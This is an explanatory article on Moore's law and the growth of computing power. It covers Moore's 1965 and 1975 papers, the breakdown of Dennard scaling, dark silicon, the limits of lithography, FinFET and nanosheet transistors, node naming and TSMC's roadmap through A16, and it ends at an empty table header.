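# Moore's law and the growth of computing power through chiplets, 3D stacking and accelerators

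## What Moore's law says

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a chemist who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, published the first version in 1965 and revised it in 1975. For decades chipmakers maintained this rate largely by making transistors smaller. They now also join several pieces of silicon in one package, stack pieces on top of each other, and design processors for the particular arithmetic that AI needs. How much these methods add depends on which quantity was doubling. Moore defined that quantity more narrowly than the popular version does, and his definition had more to do with cost.

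### Transistors, wafers, nodes and FLOPs

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current can flow from a second part, the source, to a third, the drain. Circuits of transistors store and process the ones and zeros of digital data. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, along with the wires that connect them.

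Manufacturers make many chips at once by printing the same circuit repeatedly onto a wafer, a thin round slice of silicon. They print the circuits by lithography, which transfers patterns with light. Then they cut the wafer into dies, each carrying one circuit, and mount the dies in packages that connect them to a circuit board. The share of dies that work is called the yield. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalls that Fairchild's first wafers, in 1959, were three quarters of an inch across because the material was so poor that the yield fell to zero on anything larger. Modern wafers are 300 millimetres across.

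A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, such as the N3 and N2 nodes of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The names look like lengths in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and for a while they were. According to lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, the industry first named its generations after memory chips and then, from the early 1990s, after the size of the chip's features. The official measure was half the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest metal layer. According to EDACafe (2020), marketing pressure led companies to average this figure with the length of the transistor's gate, and some later used the gate length alone. Labels such as "5 nm" and "3 nm" no longer described any physical part of the chip by 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the Semiconductor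 Industry* (2023).

The real lengths are much larger. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), a guide to the research centre imec's plans, puts the distance between neighbouring gates at the N2 node at 48 nanometres and the distance between neighbouring wires at 22 nanometres. An Arm engineer explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor could occupy. For N2, that is about 1,060 square nanometres, compared with four for a square two nanometres on a side.

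Transistors are the components of a processor, whose work in AI is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplications. A floating-point number consists of a fixed number of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10²³, so a few digits can represent very large and very small values. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. A processor's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs each second. Two chips with the same number of transistors can differ widely in FLOP/s, so Moore's law, which is about transistor counts, does not by itself describe the growth of computing power.

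### The cost curve of 1965

In the early 1960s integrated circuits were a product for NASA and the military. They cost more than the same circuit wired up from separate parts, and many engineers expected them to stay more expensive because only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked. At 20 percent, they reasoned, a circuit with eight transistors would work with a probability of 0.2 to the eighth power, or fewer than three times in a million. Mack points out that this calculation wrongly treats each transistor's failure as independent of its neighbour's. Defects take up space and land at random, like splashes of paint, so a single defect can ruin two adjacent transistors as easily as one. A chip with eight transistors therefore has a yield not far from that of eight transistors made separately.

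Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, set out to persuade such readers that integration would become the cheap way to make electronics. The article turns on a curve that relates the cost of each component to the number of components in the circuit. A component here means any transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor. In a simple circuit, adding components costs almost nothing, because they share the same bit of silicon and the same package; double the number and the cost of each nearly halves. Past some point, though, the added complexity lowers the yield, and the working circuits have to pay for the failures. In rough terms,

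cost per component = cost of making one circuit ÷ (number of components × yield).

Suppose, with invented figures, that making and packaging a circuit costs $10 regardless of how many components it contains. With 10 components and a yield of 90 percent, each working component costs $1.11. With 50 components and a yield of 60 percent, the cost falls to 33 cents. With 100 components and a yield of 20 percent, it rises to 50 cents. The 50-component circuit therefore has the lowest cost per component of the three.

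Moore put that minimum at about 50 components in 1965, up from about ten three years earlier. Improvements in manufacturing were lowering the whole cost curve and moving its lowest point towards larger circuits. Moore expected the minimum to reach about 1,000 components by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component. The original law describes the growth of this "complexity for minimum component costs", not the size of the largest chip anyone could build or the average chip on sale. It had roughly doubled every year. If that rate held for ten years, the circuits with the lowest cost per component in 1975 would contain 65,000 components.

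The evidence for this was slight. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore had drawn a line through five points, all from Fairchild, starting with a single transistor from 1959. The published figures do not quite agree, since five doublings from 50 make 1,600, not 1,000. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) conceded that he had never aimed for precision. But a physical calculation also supported the figure of 65,000 components. With the tolerances already in use, engineers could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 components to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 would need about a quarter of a square inch, which existing wafers had room for, provided the wiring took up no extra space.

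Moore also allowed that it might be cheaper to build a large system from smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected", than on one large chip. A manufacturer has to minimise the total cost of the system, including the engineering, and a very large circuit might have too few buyers to cover the cost of designing it. Chipmakers now follow a similar economic logic when they combine small dies, called chiplets, into one processor, although chiplets share a package.

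### The revision of 1975

Ten years later, the annual doubling had held up well. Doubling every year from a single transistor in 1959 gives 16 doublings by 1975, or growth of about 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) divided this growth into three factors.

The area of the most complex chips had grown about 20-fold, because manufacturers had reduced the density of defects and could make larger dies at an acceptable yield. Lines had also become finer, from about 25 micrometres wide in the first integrated circuits, in 1961, to 5 micrometres in the most advanced chip of 1975. Dividing a component's width and length by five makes room for 25 times as many components; the trend line over the full 16 years gave a factor of about 32. Together, area and line width accounted for 20 × 32 = 640-fold growth. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to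 the cleverness of circuit and device designers, who had eliminated space that earlier chips wasted on isolating and wiring components.

Because the factors multiply, they are easiest to compare as doublings:

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverness | about 100 | 6.6 |
| All three | about 65,000 | about 16 |

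Cleverness was the largest of the three factors and the least certain, because Moore calculated it as whatever growth the other two left unexplained. The total of 65,000 was also a value from the trend line. The actual chip at the end of the line, a 16,384-bit memory, had about 32,000 components by Moore's later count, which would cut the cleverness factor to about 50.

The forecast also depended on that chip because it was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory in which the active areas lie directly side by side. This left little empty space to remove, and Moore estimated that better packing could add at most another factor of four. From then on, growth would have to come from larger chips and finer lines. These two changes had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore rounded this to a doubling every two years and expected the slower rate to set in by the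 end of the decade.

The delay was a mistake, which Moore later attributed to knowing too much. Intel was working on CCD memories with four and sixteen times the capacity, which would have kept the annual doubling going for a few more years. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the packaging material could erase stored bits, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to them. The new memories never reached the market, and the slope changed at once. In 2005, Moore said there had been nine doublings in the first decade, compared with the ten forecast, and about one every 21 months after that (Microprocessor Report, 2005). The two remaining factors imply that same rate, so Moore's 1975 reasoning was more accurate than the rounded forecast he drew from it.

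The division into factors also separates two quantities that are often confused, the number of transistors on a chip and the number per square millimetre, or transistor density. Finer lines alone had accounted for five doublings in 16 years, about one every three years. Moore (2003) gave the same rate for most of the industry's history in *Keynote Transcript*, a talk to circuit engineers. Each generation took about three years and shrank lengths to about 0.7 of their former size, which halved the area of a component. At that pace, the number of transistors on a chip could double every two years only if dies also kept growing.

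### An observation that became a target

No physical law requires a doubling every two years. By Moore's account, the industry did not analyse its own pace at first, but once companies noticed the pattern, they tried to keep it going. An official roadmap then set a shared goal of a new generation every three years. Companies tried to get slightly ahead of each other, and the interval fell to two years. A company one generation behind had chips that were slower and more expensive to make, so companies had a strong reason to keep up.

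In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody argues that a published schedule also helped firms coordinate. Making chips takes many interdependent steps, and different firms supply the machines and materials for each. A company developing a new lithography machine has to know years in advance what the others will have ready, but it can't see inside their laboratories. A common target lets it plan without that access. Mody cites another historian, David Brock, who compares the law to an act of Congress, in that the leading institutions agreed to maintain it because it was useful.

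The writer Kevin Kelly takes nearly the opposite view, that the pace is inherent in the materials and people can do little to speed it up. The move from three-year to two-year generations is hard to reconcile with his view. It is less clear how much the target itself achieved, since competition might have pushed companies just as hard without a published curve. Moore seems to have been of two minds. He called the shorter interval a strong example of awareness of the trend driving the industry, but he also told an audience in 2005 that somebody else would have plotted the curves if he had not, and that the industry might not look very different. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the usual gap between new nodes was back to about three years by 2026, which is relevant to whether the doubling still holds.

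### Eighteen months, cheaper transistors and faster chips

Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology, gave the law its name, which people soon applied to more than the cost curve. By 1995 Moore was complaining, not very seriously, that it now meant "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that rises in a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traces how people extended a point about optimal manufacturing costs to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development.

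The best-known version of Moore's law is a doubling every 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told the engineers in 2003, and credited the figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. At the 2005 event, House explained that a doubling of transistors every two years was not much use for selling microprocessors, so Intel instead advertised processor performance, which doubled about every 18 months. Customers then applied the 18-month figure to transistors. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months produces about 100-fold growth, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years. Intel's own data, as Moore presented them in 2003, showed performance doubling about every 20 months.

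Falling cost per transistor is closer to the original idea, but it also depends on the price of silicon area. Chipmakers in effect sell area, and Moore put the price of finished silicon at roughly a billion dollars an acre for decades, or about 25 cents per square millimetre. Doubling the density halves the cost per transistor if that price stays flat, but saves less if it rises. Mack estimated in 2015 that the cost per unit of area had been rising by about 10 percent a year while the area of a transistor shrank by about 25 percent, so the cost per transistor was still falling by some 17 percent a year. If the cost of area ever rose fast enough to outweigh the shrinkage, chips could keep gaining transistors while each transistor became more expensive.

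Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not their speed or power use. For several decades, smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, in line with a scaling rule named after Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM. That rule began to fail in the early 2000s, but the number of components kept rising.

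## Why smaller transistors stopped giving faster processors

Dennard scaling is the rule that if a transistor's dimensions and voltages all shrink by the same factor, a chip can hold more transistors, each switching faster, without giving off more heat per square millimetre. Unlike Moore's law, which concerns only the number of transistors, it concerns what they can do with the power a chip can draw without overheating. The rule began to fail in the early 2000s, and since about 2005 the power each transistor needs has fallen too slowly for chips to run all their transistors at ever higher speeds.

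### How Dennard scaling works

In 1970 IBM wanted a memory chip cheap enough to replace some of its magnetic disks, which meant cutting the cost of main memory about a thousandfold. Critchlow (1999) recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that this required features about one micrometre across, a fifth of the existing size. Critchlow was Robert Dennard's manager, and the two decided to shrink a transistor they already understood instead of designing a new one. The same voltage across a shorter distance makes a stronger electric field, which can make a device unreliable, so they lowered the voltage along with the dimensions to keep the field constant. Within a few days, Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen had worked out how this would affect whole circuits.

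The results appear as a table in Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Call the shrinking factor k. The transistor's length, its width and the thickness of the insulating layer under its gate all fall by k, and so do the voltages. (The concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon rises by k, which keeps the internal electrical regions in proportion.)

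To turn a transistor on, a circuit has to deliver charge to its gate. The gate's capacitance, or the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. When the transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by a factor of k, the area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. The charge needed is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by k². The current delivering that charge falls only by k, so the transistor switches k times as fast. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by k², as the area does, and the power per unit of area stays the same.

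| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of k for one generation. A generation of Dennard scaling thus provided about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same heat per square millimetre. The council also writes the power as a product, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong later:

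power per area = transistors per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage².

With k = 1.4, this is 1.96 × 0.71 × 1.4 × 0.51, or 1. Voltage matters most because it is squared. The energy of each switch, capacitance times voltage squared, falls by a factor of k³, to about 0.36 of its former value.

IBM tested the rule with two sets of transistors that differed in size by a factor of five. When the large transistor's voltages and currents were divided by five, its curves closely matched those of the small one, although electrons moved about 10 percent less easily in the more heavily doped silicon. Wires scaled less well because a thinner wire has more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as it took to cross the original.

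Chipmakers did not follow the rule closely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations. This was possible because chipmakers switched to CMOS circuits, which draw current mainly while switching. A CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of its predecessor. After the mid-1990s the voltage fell in step with feature size, but designers were doubling the clock rate each generation instead of raising it by a factor of 1.4, partly by breaking each instruction into shorter steps. These faster clock rates were the main reason that power density rose about 30-fold. Processors were therefore already running hot when the voltage stopped falling.

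### The voltage floor

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a small current still leaks through because some electrons have enough thermal energy to get across. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At high operating temperature, lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts increases leakage tenfold (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006, *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*).

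Those 100 millivolts depend on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not reduce them, as the 1974 paper already noted. In principle, engineers could fix this by dividing the absolute temperature by k as well, but for k = 1.4 that means going from 27 °C to about −59 °C in one generation, and the cold would upset the scaling of the current. The problem was not urgent then, because the conventional transistor in the paper had a threshold of about 2 volts, which left plenty of room to lower it.

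By the 90-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s, most of the room to lower the threshold voltage was gone. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the best threshold for a simple 90-nanometre circuit on a 1-volt supply was 182 millivolts. Another generation of Dennard scaling would have divided this by 1.4, lowering it by 52 millivolts. Leakage current grows tenfold for every 100-millivolt reduction, so each transistor would have leaked about 3.3 times as much current. With twice as many transistors in the same area, running at 0.71 of the voltage, leakage power per square millimetre would have risen about 4.6-fold. In a well-balanced design, leakage power is about 30 percent of switching power, so on these rough figures it would have risen to about 140 percent.

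Designers could lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but this made the chip slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues found that the supply voltage had been falling slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation, and that the slowdown began even earlier in the fastest processors. The voltage had stalled at around 1 volt.

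The insulator under the gate had also reached a limit. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, significant current leaks through it when it is less than seven atoms thick. In 2007 manufacturers redesigned the gate with a different insulator, such as hafnium oxide, and transistors continued to shrink. The new material did not remove the lower limit on the threshold voltage, because the leakage that sets this limit flows between source and drain.

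Holding the voltage constant in the earlier example, with k = 1.4, multiplies the power per area by 1.96 × 0.71 × 1.4 × 1, or about 2. The heat per square millimetre therefore doubles every generation and quadruples over two, as Dennard and colleagues projected in 2006.

The heat a chip can get rid of limits how much switching it can do. The maximum number of switching events per second is the chip's power budget divided by the energy of each event. Under Dennard scaling, that energy fell to 0.36 of its previous value with each generation, so the same power budget allowed about 2.7 times as much switching. If the voltage stays constant, only the capacitance falls, so the energy drops to 0.71 and the budget allows 1.4 times as much. The number of transistors doubles in both cases, so Moore's law can hold while the gain in usable computing from each generation shrinks by almost half.

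### From faster clocks to more cores

By the late 1990s, clock rates had risen about 3,000-fold in 25 years. Critchlow attributed a factor of about 100 to faster transistors and the remaining factor of about 30 to better circuits and designs. According to The Shape of Code, the rise ended in 2007.

In 2004, chipmakers began using their extra transistors to put more cores on each die, according to *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013). A core is a complete processor that can run its own sequence of instructions. Intel's desktop processors went from two cores to six by about 2010.

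Two cores running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits need less voltage. At 80 percent of the voltage, each switching event takes 64 percent of the energy. In the 2006 IBM projection, lowering the voltage modestly over two generations could allow four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32 percent faster, with no increase in total power. Ideal scaling would have doubled the speed of each processor. The projection assumed that manufacturers could control small variations in threshold voltage between transistors, which were then a serious obstacle to running at low voltage.

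Extra cores help only if the work can be divided among them. Amdahl's law expresses the limit. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel on N equal cores, then

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/N).

A program that is 95 percent parallel runs about nine times as fast on 16 cores, and by Amdahl's law no number of cores can make it more than 20 times as fast. Faster clocks had also sped up the serial 5 percent, with no effort from programmers. The computer architect Hennessy (2020) lists Amdahl's law as the end of the "easy" multicore era.

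### Dark silicon

If a chip can't switch all its transistors at full speed at once, some have to stay off. Engineers call the inactive part of the chip dark silicon, a term that the University of Washington's *Dark Silicon* credits to Mike Mueller of the chip designer Arm. At constant voltage and full clock speed, the share of a chip that can be active halves with each generation.

Early measurements showed a somewhat slower decline. *Dark Silicon* (Butler, 2013) reproduces an experiment by the designers of GreenDroid, a prototype mobile processor. They covered a 40-square-millimetre chip with copies of a small arithmetic circuit and calculated how much of the chip could run at full speed on 3 watts. The share was 5 percent at TSMC's 90-nanometre node and 1.8 percent at 45 nanometres, a 2.8-fold drop compared with the fourfold drop the theory predicts. The designers credited the difference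 to one-off manufacturing improvements, such as straining the silicon.

The best-known projections are from Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*. They combined forecasts for future transistors with data on existing Intel and AMD processors and on 12 parallel programs. Their hypothetical chips had 111 square millimetres for cores and 125 watts to run them, the same as a four-core Intel processor of the time. For each program and future node, they searched for the fastest arrangement of cores and counted any leftover area as dark.

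"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" (2011) projected that 21 percent of a chip would have to be dark, or powered off, at 22 nanometres, then a year away, and more than half at 8 nanometres. The average speedup by 2024 would be 7.9-fold, compared with the 32-fold that five doublings would give. Under a more conservative forecast for transistors, which the paper described as closer to recent history, chips would reach 8 nanometres in 2018 with a speedup of only 3.7-fold.

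These percentages are much lower than GreenDroid's, largely because a phone has so little power available. Three watts over 40 square millimetres is 0.075 watts per square millimetre, while the 2011 study allowed about 1.1, or 15 times as much. The study's dark area was also only partly due to power. Eight of the 12 programs sped up no more than tenfold even with 500 watts, because they could not keep more cores busy. In the 2013 version of the work, the ideal chip at 8 nanometres had 442 cores, but 35 were enough for 90 percent of its speedup.

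The forecast was right that power would hold processors back, but the more optimistic of its two sets of assumptions overestimated clock speeds. Those assumptions, based on the industry roadmap, implied that an existing Intel core would run at 11.78 GHz by the 8-nanometre node, whereas desktop processors have stayed at roughly 4 to 6 GHz. High-end processors have also exceeded the forecast's fixed power limit of 125 watts. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor released in 2022, can draw up to 700 watts.

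It is harder to say whether half of a modern chip is dark, because designers rarely leave a large block of identical cores switched off, which would mean paying for silicon they could not use. They can instead run all the cores more slowly, or speed some up while others are idle, which Intel and AMD were already advertising as a "turbo mode" by 2011. They can also give more area to on-chip memory, which switches less often than arithmetic circuits. These methods keep a chip within its power budget without leaving a dark region that could be measured and compared with the forecast.

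The result also depended heavily on the kind of work. When Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues applied their method to ray tracing, a highly parallel graphics task, the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 small cores and only 8 percent dark silicon. For less parallel work, a designer can fill the spare area with circuits that each do one job using little energy and stay off the rest of the time. Engineers on a panel reported by the design-software company Cadence expected any processor to have some dark silicon and agreed that the future lay in specialised processors.

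## The predicted limits of shrinking, and how shrinking went on

Power limited how fast transistors could run, but it did not stop them from shrinking. Engineers had been predicting that shrinking would end since at least the 1970s, usually for sound physical reasons. Light seemed too coarse to print finer patterns, insulators too thin to hold back current, and channels too short for the gate to control. Parts were also becoming so small that a few atoms more or less would change how they behaved. Most of these predictions were right about the method then in use, but engineers found replacements that have kept density rising, though by much less per node than before.

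### How fine a pattern light can print

In lithography, light from a patterned mask passes through a lens onto a wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive film. Diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes an edge, blurs lines that lie too close together. The finest repeating pattern a machine can print is

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ covers everything else, such as the mask and the resist. With typical values for about 1980 (a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an aperture of 0.3 and a k₁ of 0.8), the formula gives 1.2 micrometres.

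Predictions of the end of optical lithography go back to 1977, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography* recounts that the industry feared a "sub-micron barrier" in the 1980s and planned to switch to X-rays, which required a particle accelerator as the light source and masks made of fragile membranes. A 1991 article excerpted in Optics & Photonics News' *Looking Back* (2021), Moore in 1995 and Byte's *Limits of Computing* (1997) each put the limit at a smaller size, and optical machines passed all of these limits.

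| Forecast | Expected limit of optical lithography | When chipmakers passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | about 1 micrometre | about 1990 |
| 1991 | about 0.3 micrometres | about 1997 |
| 1995 | about 0.18 micrometres | about 2001 |
| 1997 | about 0.1 micrometres | about 2003 |

Moore conceded that "some of us" had said the same about one micrometre, but thought that this time the materials would force a change. Byte's columnist reasoned that the wavelength could be no greater than the smallest feature. Of the three terms in the formula, however, wavelength turned out to matter least, falling from 436 to 193 nanometres, a factor of 2.3. Larger lenses, and later a film of water between the lens and the wafer, raised the aperture from 0.3 to 1.35, a factor of 4.5. Better masks and resists reduced k₁ by a factor of up to 3.2, from 0.8 towards 0.25, the minimum for a repeating pattern in one exposure.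 Some masks, for example, shift the light from one opening by half a wave relative to its neighbour, so that the two cancel out in the gap between them. The three factors multiply to about 32, enough to lower the limit from 1.2 micrometres to 36 nanometres.

Manufacturers got below 36 nanometres by printing a single layer in several passes, with each set of lines falling in the gaps left by the one before. According to Flagello, a researcher at the lithography company Nikon, by 2016 factories were printing features about 10 nanometres across, one twentieth of the wavelength of the light used.

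Every extra pass costs money and has to line up with the others. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography avoids many of these passes by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The main difficulty is that almost everything absorbs this light. Moore had warned in 1995 that the industry would soon need such wavelengths. Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror is a stack of thin molybdenum and silicon layers that reflects about 70 percent of the light, so only about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) is left after 11 reflections. To produce enough light, a laser strikes some 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second and turns each one into a glowing plasma.

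Forecasts for EUV, by contrast, were too optimistic. A speaker on the 2014 panel reported by Semiconductor Engineering recalled a 2002 presentation that called it the next big thing. In 2007 it still lacked a light source of about 200 watts and a sufficiently sensitive resist, according to the University of Trieste's lecture slides *What's next*. Samsung and TSMC did not bring it into volume production until around 2019.

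A newer version, High-NA EUV, raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the theoretical minimum half-pitch from about 10 nanometres to 6. Intel plans to use it for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028. TSMC has no plans to use it for any node through 2029, and its executive Kevin Zhang called the machines "very, very expensive" in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). In October 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company would start using it in 2030, when he expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production (张, 2026, in *台积电法说会*).

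### Leaking insulators, short channels and stray atoms

In 1972 Carver Mead, who gave Moore's law its name, and Bruce Hoeneisen calculated how small a transistor could become and still switch. They found two main obstacles. The insulator under the gate would break down if it became too thin for the voltage across it. And if the channel was too short, the electric field around the drain would reach the source and pull current across even when the gate was off. They concluded that the shortest workable channel was about a tenth as long as the shortest then in use. They envisaged chips with up to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, whereas Nvidia's H100 has nearly 10 billion in the same area.

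In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in the journal *Science* that electrons would tunnel through the gate's insulator, crossing a barrier they lack the energy to climb. He also warned about the impurity atoms that manufacturers add to the channel to set its electrical properties. These atoms land at random, so the number in a channel typically varies by roughly the square root of the average. The variation is about 100 atoms, or 1 percent, when the average is 10,000, but it rises to 10 percent when the average is 100, and neighbouring transistors then switch at noticeably different voltages. Packan knew of no solutions to these problems.

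Tunnelling did stop the thinning of silicon dioxide, the original insulator, at about 1.2 nanometres. The insulators that replaced it from 2007, such as hafnium oxide, could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. That control depends on capacitance, which is proportional to k ÷ thickness, where k (unrelated to k₁ in lithography) measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9, and hafnium oxide about 20, so in principle 6 nanometres of hafnium oxide gives the gate as much control as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide. The thicker layer leaks much less current because tunnelling falls exponentially with thickness. These "high-k" insulators also needed a metal gate, because the older silicon gate worked poorly with them.

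Even with the new insulators, transistors with short channels still leaked current. In a flat transistor, the gate lies on top of the silicon, and current can leak through deeper layers that the drain controls better than the gate does. In a fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright wall, and the gate wraps over its top and both sides, so every part of the channel is close to the gate. Because the gate has stronger control, the channel needs few impurity atoms, which removes much of the random variation that worried Packan.

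Fins also fit more channel into the same area, because current flows along the sides as well as the top. Intel's 14-nanometre node had one fin every 42 nanometres. Each fin was about 42 nanometres high and 8 wide, which gives 2 × 42 + 8 = 92 nanometres of channel width. Researchers reported a working fin transistor in 1999. Intel put fins into production in 2011, and TSMC began trial production of its first fin node, at 16 nanometres, in 2013.

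Fins still lack a gate on their bottom side, and a designer can widen a transistor only by adding a whole fin. The nanosheet transistor replaces the fin with several stacked horizontal ribbons of silicon, each surrounded by the gate. To make it, the manufacturer grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cuts them into strips, and dissolves the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon ribbons suspended by their ends. Gate material then fills the gaps. Three ribbons, each 30 nanometres wide and 5 thick, provide 3 × 2 × (30 + 5) = 210 nanometres of channel width. The designer can make the ribbons wider for speed or narrower to save power.

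Samsung started production with this design in 2022. TSMC kept fins through its N3 node and switched to the new design with N2, which entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. Fins lasted longer than Rob Aitken of Arm had expected on the 2014 panel, where he predicted that they would start to reach their limits at 7 nanometres and that gates surrounding the channel would appear at 5.

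### The roadmap that put the end at 2021

The industry made a more formal prediction in the 2015 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, published in July 2016, which gave 2021 as the year after which shrinking transistors further would no longer be economical. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) took this as the industry's acknowledgement that Moore's law was about to end. But according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), the roadmap also predicted that manufacturers would probably keep increasing density by layering transistors vertically. HPCwire reported that it also forecast gates that surround the channel, and perhaps vertical nanowires, around 2019.

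The forecast was partly right. TSMC introduced N3 in 2022 and N2 in 2025, so chipmakers evidently still found new nodes worth paying for. But the distance between neighbouring gates has hardly changed, from about 51 nanometres at N5 in 2020 to 48 at N2, while the distance between wires has fallen from about 28 nanometres to 22. The area given by multiplying the two spacings has therefore shrunk by only about a quarter in five years, whereas two halvings would have shrunk it by three quarters. Vertical layering is far behind the roadmap, and no chipmaker yet sells processors with one transistor built on top of another.

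The analyst Dan Hutcheson, who has defended Moore's law since the 1990s, puts his record against such predictions at 38 to 0 in Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*. He keeps the score himself and counts every outcome as either an end or a continuation. The 2015 roadmap doesn't fit either category very well, because shrinking went on but the lengths the roadmap was mainly about nearly stopped falling.

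### Why the names kept falling

If gates and wires have shrunk so little, much of the gain in density since N5 must have come from elsewhere. Designers have made the standard building blocks of logic shorter, by using fewer fins per transistor and fewer wires across each block, and have rearranged the contacts to waste less space. Engineers call this design-technology co-optimisation. It makes a chip denser without shrinking any particular length, so a node's name could no longer correspond to a single dimension.

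Companies went on naming nodes as though each name matched a length on the chip. Each number in the series 14, 10, 7, 5 is roughly 0.7 times the one before, whatever happens to the actual lengths. TSMC's 16-nanometre node, for instance, combined the new fins with essentially the same wiring as its 20-nanometre node.

TSMC names its newer processes in ångströms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for 1.4 nanometres. If the names were lengths, going from N2 to A14 would multiply density by (20 ÷ 14)², or about 2.04. TSMC promises to multiply logic density by 1.23.

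### Power from the back of the wafer

Until recently, all of a chip's wiring sat on top of its transistors. Power wires shared that space with signal wires, and current had to pass down through more than a dozen layers of ever thinner metal. A processor that draws 700 watts at 0.8 volts needs 875 amperes. At that current, a path with a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm would lose 44 millivolts, more than 5 percent of the supply. The designer has to raise the supply voltage to compensate, which wastes power.

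Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the silicon. The manufacturer builds the transistors and signal wiring on the front, bonds that face to a second wafer for support, and turns the stack over. It then grinds away the original wafer until the transistors lie just under the surface, and builds thick power wires there. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* compares ways of connecting these wires to the transistors. Intel's PowerVia brings power up to the transistor's contact, while TSMC's Super Power Rail connects directly to each source and drain. TSMC says its version saves the most area, but it is also the most complex and expensive to make.

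TSMC will introduce backside power delivery with its A16 node, which is otherwise close to N2P, an improved version of N2. TSMC says A16 will be 8 to 10 percent faster than N2P at the same voltage, or use 15 to 20 percent less power at the same speed, with 7 to 10 percent higher density.

Reports give both 2026 and 2027 for the start of A16 production because the dates refer to different events. Zhang told Tom's Hardware that the process would be ready for production in 2026, but that volume production depends on customers and should begin in 2027. In April 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reported a delay to 2027. A few weeks later, a TSMC vice president said that A16 was on track for the second half of 2026, according to *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026), and Wccftech gave the fourth quarter. The right date is 2027 when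 comparing nodes by the year in which they produce chips in quantity.

### Smaller steps

TSMC's figures show how much the gain from each node has fallen. Some are for logic alone and others are for a mixed chip, which TSMC defines as 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analogue circuits.

| Node | Volume production | Density gain |
|---|---|---|
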